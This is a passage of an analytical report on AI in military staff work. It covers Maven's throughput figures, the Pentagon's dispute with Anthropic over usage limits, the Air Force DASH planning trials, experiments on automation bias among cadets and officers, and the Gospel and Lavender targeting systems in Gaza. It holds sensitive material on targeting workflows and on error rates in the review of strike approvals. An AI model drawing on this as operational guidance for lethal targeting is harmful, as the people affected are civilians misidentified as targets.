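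If people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, as Cukor estimated, software that did all the gathering would let each of them do about 33 times as much analysis. Doing the same work with 20 people instead of 2,000 requires a factor of 100. The remaining factor of three must come from faster analysis, less checking, work that moved out of the cell, or a difference in who was counted. Cukor was speaking loosely, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that automated data gathering explains a large part of Maven's gain. That part is welcome, because analysts lose nothing of value when they no longer have to fetch printouts.

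Army leaders have wanted to go further, hoping Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds apiece if two people had to review every case. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in an empty desert, but it is very little for a vehicle beside a barn.

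CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", citing the fact that people still validate the labels and assign the tasks. This shows that people have the chance to exercise judgment. Showing that the quality of their judgment hasn't suffered would require a count of errors before and after Maven, which neither CSIS nor Probasco gives.

### From targets to ammunition and budgets

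In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

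According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (September 2026), Maven now also handles logistics, unit readiness, supply chains and budget data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. The war with Iran also showed that planners lacked a good way to weigh operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

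Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best in logistics, so this expansion may improve decisions more reliably than faster targeting does. A planner who can see that a certain missile will run out in five weeks can save it for targets that need it. But putting everything in one system can also make mistakes harder to notice. A wrong entry in one of eight separate systems could conflict with the others and make somebody suspicious. When one system feeds every screen, the intelligence officer, the planner and the supply officer may all agree because they see the same wrong entry.

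Maven is also only part of a larger plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide this plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. Without these, the Pentagon can count the people who use its software but will struggle to tell whether they make better decisions.

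Usage figures elsewhere in the Pentagon have the same weakness. In 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million people used any AI at work. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for commercial AI models, according to a press release that DefenseScoop (2026) quotes. Some of them had little choice, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), who described an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another official said that 20 minutes with a paid AI model at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to email.

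### When a supplier sets limits

Until 2026, Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Palantir's platform can work with many models, but few had permission to run on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on those networks, after partnering with Palantir in November 2024. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

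Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These prohibitions are judgments in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense because they settle in advance which outcomes are unacceptable, though a company made them instead of a commander. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later.

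The Pentagon objected to more than the contract. In a memorandum, Michael noted that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the company's concerns to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding and said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

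On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries, according to DefenseScoop. The department made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in northern California set aside the designation under the narrower law on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

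The majority in Washington read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On the kill switch, the majority replied that Anthropic influences how each new Claude will behave when it trains the model. The judges thought that the armed forces could not escape this by keeping an old model "trapped in amber." Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

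The department and the supplier each have a serious point about military judgment. An officer who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work when it is needed, and voters can remove a government but not a software company. On the other hand, allowing "any lawful use" moves the value choices to the department's own lawyers and commanders rather than removing them, and a supplier who thinks a system is too unreliable to fire weapons by itself may know something they don't.

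The court's argument about training applies to every company that supplies a language model, not only Anthropic. They all shape their models in training and release new versions, so the military can't avoid this kind of influence by changing suppliers. The parties to a contract can see a ban written into it and argue about it, but nobody negotiates over a model's tendency to recommend the faster of two plans, which may affect many more decisions in an ordinary week.

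OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and its limits covered much the same subjects as Anthropic's. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI also built its own safeguards to keep the models behaving as they should.

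Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had wanted. The original six-month deadline was 27 August, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that later memos extended it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that people who had learned to rely on Claude would be harder to change than the software. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that the Maven part had moved months earlier. In October, a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

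On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

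Whoever wins the lawsuit, Michael's lesson about relying on a single model still applies. The Pentagon had used only one for its classified work, and would have been in trouble even if that model had merely fallen behind. It now uses several. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. His account comes from one side of the lawsuit and covers only popularity and speed. It doesn't show whether the new models weigh a mistaken strike against a missed one as Claude did. A staff would have to test that again after every change of model.

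### DASH 2: ten seconds and thirty times the options

The most direct evidence on whether AI improves staff work comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, tested one step, called weapon pairing in Maven's sequence, in which crews choose the best available weapon for a target already identified. Six industry teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build tools to help them.

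According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the AI tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. The tools were about as accurate as the human crews.

A tool that produces many more options at the same accuracy also produces many more bad ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. One tool had a validity rate of 70 per cent, so about 90 options in a set of 300 from it would not work. The developers could have raised the rate above 90 per cent by changing one algorithm, but that would still leave up to 30 invalid options. An officer who spent thirty seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to review the set for one problem. In practice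 the officer will look at only the first few, so the order of the list matters more than its length.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the tests, gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The general said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. The software was still around 120 times faster, but it produced only about three times as many options, a tenth of the official multiple. The two sets of figures may measure different things, such as the output for one problem and the output for a whole session.

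The general also said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The general's example was a tool that matches a target with a heat-seeking weapon when the sky is too cloudy for the weapon's sensor. Such an error is easy to miss because the plan looks finished: the weapon is in range and could destroy the target on a clear day. To notice the problem, an officer has to know how the sensor works and remember to check the weather, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save. The general partly blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account.

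### DASH 3: the best tool against tired people

The third experiment, in September 2025, was harder. Participants had to produce whole courses of action for a battle, such as how to attack along a chosen route with the right refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance, or where to send aircraft after their base was damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's results. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 per cent. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs.

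The 49-point gap is far too big to dismiss, and the people were professionals from the United States, Canada and Britain, but the Air Force had set out to make their job difficult. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports an interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work and openly acknowledged this. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also covered ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour for problems outside their normal work, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

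The people also had to work without their usual tools. Real command networks contain classified data on how weapons perform, and clearing new software to run on them can take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people forgot some of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This is an advantage in war, when staff officers will also face unfamiliar problems while short of sleep. But the experiment is weaker evidence of how the tools would compare with a crew working on its own speciality with data it has used for years.

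Before the exercise, the winning company's developers put all the data into a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into something their software could use. The time of under a minute covers only generating the plans, not this preparation. A team can tidy 20 pages before an exercise, but in a war the pages change every few hours, and a headquarters would need either people to tidy them all night or software that can use them as they are. Cukor's complaint about the 97 per cent applies here too.

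Seven teams took part, and Henley gives only the highest score, which also slightly overstates how well the tools perform. If all seven tools had a true rate of 80 per cent and the judges scored 30 plans from each, chance alone would lift the best score to nearly 90 per cent. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but an air force buying one of these tools should expect less than 97. The score of a typical tool would be more useful.

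Weather caused the fault the general described in DASH 2, but it was mostly missing from DASH 3. The simulation could not fully handle weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, as a closed airfield or a delay. Responding to a notice that an airfield is closed is much easier than working out from a forecast that a heat-seeking weapon will be useless over one valley at dawn. The better score in DASH 3 therefore does not show that developers have fixed the earlier fault.

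Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a workable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and cutting this step to one minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. The steps surely differ in length, and developers can build tools for the other 12. Until they do, a headquarters may get its options sooner but still have to wait for other steps, such as confirming that tanker aircraft are available. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

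The judges scored whether plans were viable, meaning that a force could carry them out, but a commander can have several viable plans and still choose badly among them. The briefing had also supplied the commander's intent, so most of the judgment about aims was complete before the timed task began. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to outperform people when the judgment is defined and the data are good, as they were here. DASH 3 supports that expectation but does not settle the harder cases, in which the staff have to work out what the commander should want.

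### People, machines and both together

A headquarters deciding whether to buy such a tool needs to compare how its staff perform with and without it. DASH 2 was set up to make that comparison, but its published figures for speed and number of options describe the software's output. The headline result of DASH 3 compares the best machine with people who had no machine. These results don't measure the quality of the final plan a crew would send to its commander after using the tool.

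A commander needs only one viable plan. If a human team offers three plans and each has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent, provided that the mistakes are independent. They often won't be, since a team that has misread the range of a jammer will probably make the same mistake in all three plans. Still, the gap between people and machines narrows a good deal if somebody can tell which plan is viable. If nobody can, more plans won't help much, whether people or machines produce them.

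The participants' accounts suggest how a mixed team might work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told the Air Force that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is a sensible way to use a draft, but the result then depends on whether the officer finds the missing 20 per cent, and officers may not know where to look if they did not write the plan.

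A fairer test would give the same problems to people alone, tools alone and people with tools, and would include some problems from the participants' normal work. Judges would score the final plans without knowing who or what wrote them. They would time the whole job, including data preparation, and someone would play an enemy who reacts. The test could also measure how well officers find a tool's errors, since in DASH 3 about 3% of the best tool's plans were bad, compared with 52% of the officers' own. To do this, the judges could add faulty plans to the tool's output and count how many the officers catch.

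## How well do military personnel weigh a machine's advice?

The Air Force's DASH trials measured how good the software's plans were, but not how well officers could tell the good plans from the bad. A few researchers have studied that skill, or people's trust in such software, among soldiers, officers and cadets. The experiments so far don't show that people weigh the advice well, but they don't support the assumption that people will approve whatever the machine recommends either. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical writers often make this assumption.

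### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when an analyst confirms that a combine harvester is a launcher because the software has drawn a red box round it. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a tank that has no box round it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject output they ought to follow. An officer shows it by insisting that a vehicle is a launcher when the software has correctly marked it as a harvester and there is good evidence that the software is better at telling the two apart.

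Whether someone ought to follow a machine depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose an officer and a program each label aircraft as friendly or hostile. The officer is right with probability h, the program is right with probability m, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the program is

m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)).

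If the officer is right 77 per cent of the time and the program 95 per cent, the program is right in 85 per cent of their disagreements, and the officer should usually accept its answer. If the program is right only half the time, it is right in 23 per cent of their disagreements, and the officer should keep their own answer. Refusing to follow the program is therefore algorithm aversion in the first case but sensible in the second. This calculation leaves out how serious each mistake would be, which could lead a careful officer to accept the program's "friendly" and still question its "hostile".

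### Two air-defence disasters

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use this as an example of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgment.

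The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker version of this claim. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. But Aegis supplied only data such as altitude, speed and transponder codes, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was, so they had no finding of "airliner" to overrule. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they interpreted the data as showing the F-14 fighter they feared. The crew certainly misused good data from a machine, but this is not a clear case of people refusing a machine's advice.

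The standard example of automation bias is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a chain of human and machine failures, including errors in automated tracking and identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

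The inquiry also noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. A crew that follows its training may have no personal bias to correct. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute excessive trust to a decision by senior officers, rather than to the operator's psychology, when standing procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants.

Accidents like these show that both errors can kill people, but not how common either error is, because cases where a crew rightly overrules a false alarm don't usually lead to an inquiry. To estimate the rates, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answer and control the machine's advice.

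### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of the features completely.

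After participants answered each question in the test, a supposed team member usually offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its identification was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

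The main result was that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so. The chance was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

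The curve counts changes towards both right and wrong advice, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. Its upper end also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with AI background, from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent, which is better evidence that knowledge helps.

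In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
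|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in easy rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, adjusted prediction | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled as extensively tested as for one labelled as still in training, but labelling the adviser as a human or an AI made little difference. The comparable civilians barely responded to either kind of label.

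### What the percentages count

The two sets of figures for wrong advice measure the same kind of mistake, but as shares of different totals. The 3.9 per cent is 20 errors in 516 rounds, and the 9.0 per cent is 143 errors in 1,592. These totals appear to cover every easy round with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and an AI should have advised them in four-ninths of these, or about 524, which is close to the 516 above.

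But people could follow wrong advice only when the AI was wrong, which was about half the time. Dividing the 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8 per cent, and dividing the 143 errors by half of 1,592 gives 18.0 per cent. These are close to the adjusted figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and allows for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and background in and beliefs about AI. The adjusted figures are the useful ones for a commander who wants to know how often people will follow bad advice when they get it. The cadets' figure is imprecise because there were few of them, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

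Even the adjusted figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was. With only two possible answers, some wrong advice must have matched a wrong first answer, so the participant had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 cadet rounds and 414 civilian rounds. On that assumption, cadets gave up the right answer in about 10 per cent of those rounds and civilians in about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than in the published figures.

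The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, but the AI gave the cadets correct advice in only about 258 easy rounds. Taken literally, the aversion figures mean that both the cadets and the civilians rejected almost nine out of ten correct pieces of advice.

The likely explanation is that the paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, around 199 of the 229 cases were agreement, and only about 30 were refusals to correct a mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer, but the trial counts suggest that it also treats agreement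 as rejection, which is a bigger fault. The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent therefore can't be read as levels of distrust, and they don't support the paper's conclusions that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that the two groups were equally averse.

The finding on wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and in high-stakes decisions made the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. In their model, knowing more about AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The difference between cadets and civilians could also reflect who applies to West Point and who gets in, or the arrival of ChatGPT between the two surveys. The civilians had scored 52 per cent in practice, close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice that sounds competent. But the gap remains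 after the model adjusts for practice scores, so task skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The experiment also favored cadets who stuck to their own answers, because the AI was right about half the time. By the formula above, anyone more accurate than that would have done best to ignore it. The cadets sensibly responded to the adviser's label, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the one in training. Armed forces hope to buy software that is right much more often, and officers who resisted it as firmly as these cadets resisted the test's AI would reject many good corrections.

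### When the decision is to shoot

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to the decision to approve an attack than aircraft identification tasks do, because it used a realistic replica of a targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

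This is the largest of the military experiments and the most relevant to targeting. It shows that the source of a recommendation affects what people do with it. The participants were not clearly wrong to care about the source, because willingness to approve a strike is not a measure of accuracy. Someone may be right to demand stronger evidence from a machine before risking twenty civilian lives if the machine is new and its failures are hard to foresee. The participants also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a busy night. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

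In an Australian experiment, the machine's advice made no measurable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a rifle, a camera, a handgun or a phone. The cadets were to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

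The cadets were not very reliable at judging the clips themselves. In the sharper version of one set, they decided correctly far less often when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. If the published model is an ordinary logistic one, its coefficients imply that they were right in roughly 93 per cent of cases with a rifle and 29 per cent with a camera. A correct label could have prevented some of these mistaken shootings, but the cadets chose no better with correct labels than with wrong ones or none.

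Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong, and suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it still provides some evidence against assuming that people will obey whatever appears on the screen.

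More senior officers have mostly answered questions about trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and effects, and the officers rated their trust in it on a scale later converted to run from zero to one.

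Average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology put the most civilians at risk. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had the same technology made no difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

These officers do not trust machines unconditionally, but they rated descriptions and never had to accept or reject advice. A person can express scepticism about AI in a seminar and still approve its recommendations repeatedly during a shift. The descriptions also included how many civilians and soldiers the technology would kill or save, which an officer in a headquarters would know only as an estimate, if at all.

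### Why better software can get less checking

Among officers in Lushenko's study, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI and 0.59 for the least precise. It is reasonable to trust a more precise system more, but people who trust a system more also tend to check it less. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

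Suppose a program labels 90 out of 100 vehicles correctly. Its users often see mistakes, so they stay alert and catch eight of the ten. A new version labels 98 out of 100 correctly, but errors are now so rare that users stop looking closely and catch only one in ten. An average of 1.8 errors per 100 vehicles then get through, compared with two before, even though the software makes only a fifth as many errors.

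The users have good reason to check less, because checking has become a poor use of their time and they may do more good elsewhere. But checking less becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the fields fill with harvesters and the program's accuracy drops to 80 per cent, the alert users would let through 4 errors in every 100 labels, while the relaxed ones would let through 18. The relaxed users would also be slow to notice the drop, because checking was how they found errors. People who have not checked for years may also have lost the skill.

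A headquarters that wants people to catch rare errors could add some deliberately. Airport security does this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens, which gives screeners something to find and lets managers count what they miss. An intelligence staff could mix old images of known decoys into the queue, provided the system removes them before anyone can order a strike.

### When a whole staff makes the same mistake

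Participants in these experiments worked alone, whereas a strike normally passes through several people, which should help catch errors. If an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander each catch 70 per cent of wrong labels, and they check independently, only 2.7 per cent get past all three.

The analyst, legal adviser and commander who approve a target seldom check it independently. The legal adviser sees that the analyst has confirmed the target, and the commander sees both approvals. Suppose the analyst catches 70 per cent of the wrong labels, but the other two, reassured by the earlier approvals, each catch only 20 per cent of those that reach them. About 19 per cent of the wrong labels then get through, roughly seven times as many as if each person had caught 70 per cent, although the file has the same three signatures. If the error is in data that all three rely on, such as an old population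 survey, adding a fourth reviewer would not help.

Something like this happened on the Vincennes. Once somebody called the aircraft an F-14, the label spread over the ship's internal voice circuits, and mistaken reports of a descent then seemed to confirm it. A label from software can start the same process with more authority, because everyone sees it at once and it appears to come from outside the group.

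Rank and responsibility probably add to the effect. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and argues that this social influence is likely to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders set the norms. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because doing so lets them share the blame if things go wrong. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested them on a working staff. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to find out how much the organisation's procedures contribute.

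A simple precaution would be to show the second reviewer the raw image before the software's label or the analyst's verdict. If this restored independent checking throughout, the share of errors getting through would fall from 19 to 2.7 per cent. It would take extra time, so a headquarters might reserve it for targets near civilians.

### What might improve the odds

None of these experiments tested an experienced staff using a system they had worked with for months, while short of sleep and facing an enemy trying to fool the software. Experience might teach officers exactly where a program fails, or that checking it is usually a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The experiments also used short labels or recommendations about single targets, while language models now write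 whole plans with fluent justifications. Officers may find a well-written but flawed plan harder to reject than a wrong label on an image.

The test may also have protected the participants by making them commit to an answer before seeing any advice. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. Committing first forces people to look for themselves, and it could be a good rule for a headquarters. But every participant worked this way, so the test couldn't measure how much it helped.

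Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft and military air defence, and look for remedies in training, design and organisational processes. Experiments support showing two kinds of information on the screen. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser when they read that it had completed extensive testing, though test results help only if the tests are honest, recent and match the conditions in which the system is used. In the Israeli study, showing people more of the underlying information removed their preference for human sources and, according to the abstract, led them to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

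Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which this was more likely when explanations were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. An explanation such as "long vehicle, netting, radio signal nearby" may reassure an analyst without helping. Showing the original image and the time of the intercepted signal would give the analyst something to check.

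General warnings seem less effective. The Australian cadets knew that the labels could be wrong, and apparently ignored them all, including the correct ones. Telling the cadets when the labels fail, such as in poor light or with objects under netting, might have let them use the other labels, though nobody has tested this.

The evidence for teaching officers about AI comes mostly from comparing people who already knew different amounts about it. In the nine-country study, people who knew a little changed their answers more readily than those who knew almost nothing, and only people who knew much more than average relied on the AI less. If teaching has the same effect as these existing differences in knowledge, a one-day introduction to AI could make some officers more likely to follow bad advice.

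## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show about AI-assisted targeting?

In Israel's war in Gaza and the American attack on Iran, military staffs used AI to find targets under pressure. The evidence from these wars is much messier than evidence from an experiment. Neither military has published its targeting records, so most of what outsiders know comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

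### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the two best-known Israeli systems in articles for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) covers Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. *Lavender* (2024) covers a system that marks people. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for that article.

Gospel's main attraction was the number of targets it could produce. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, recalled that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. The military explained on its website that Gospel gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between this recommendation and the researcher's own identification. A researcher who always agreed with the system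 would meet that goal even if some of its recommendations were wrong.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. People had to decide who counted as a member in the training data. One source said that this data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. People also had to choose the score above which someone became a suspect. The list had 37,000 names at its peak, but a source said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set that threshold.

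About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. The true figure could easily be higher, because lowering the threshold adds less certain matches, and the error rate at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate at another. The staff also checked for affiliation, which is a looser test than whether someone takes part in fighting.

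An officer then reviewed each name. One source spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have few or no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the other errors the sources described, such as marking a policeman, a militant's relative, a man with the same name as a militant, or somebody using a militant's old phone.

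At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A hundred analysts working forty hours a week could have given every name a full hour in just over nine weeks, so although the software made a very short review possible, the length of the list didn't require one. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above for more targets, which better explains the 20 seconds.

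The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this disagreement is about words, since scoring people for likely membership is a form of prediction even if a database does it. The disagreement about independent examination is more serious. Both sides could be partly right if the rules required a proper check and tired officers skipped it. Six anonymous sources can't establish how often that happened, but the military's logs could, because they should record when an officer opened each file and approved it.

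### Twenty civilians per strike

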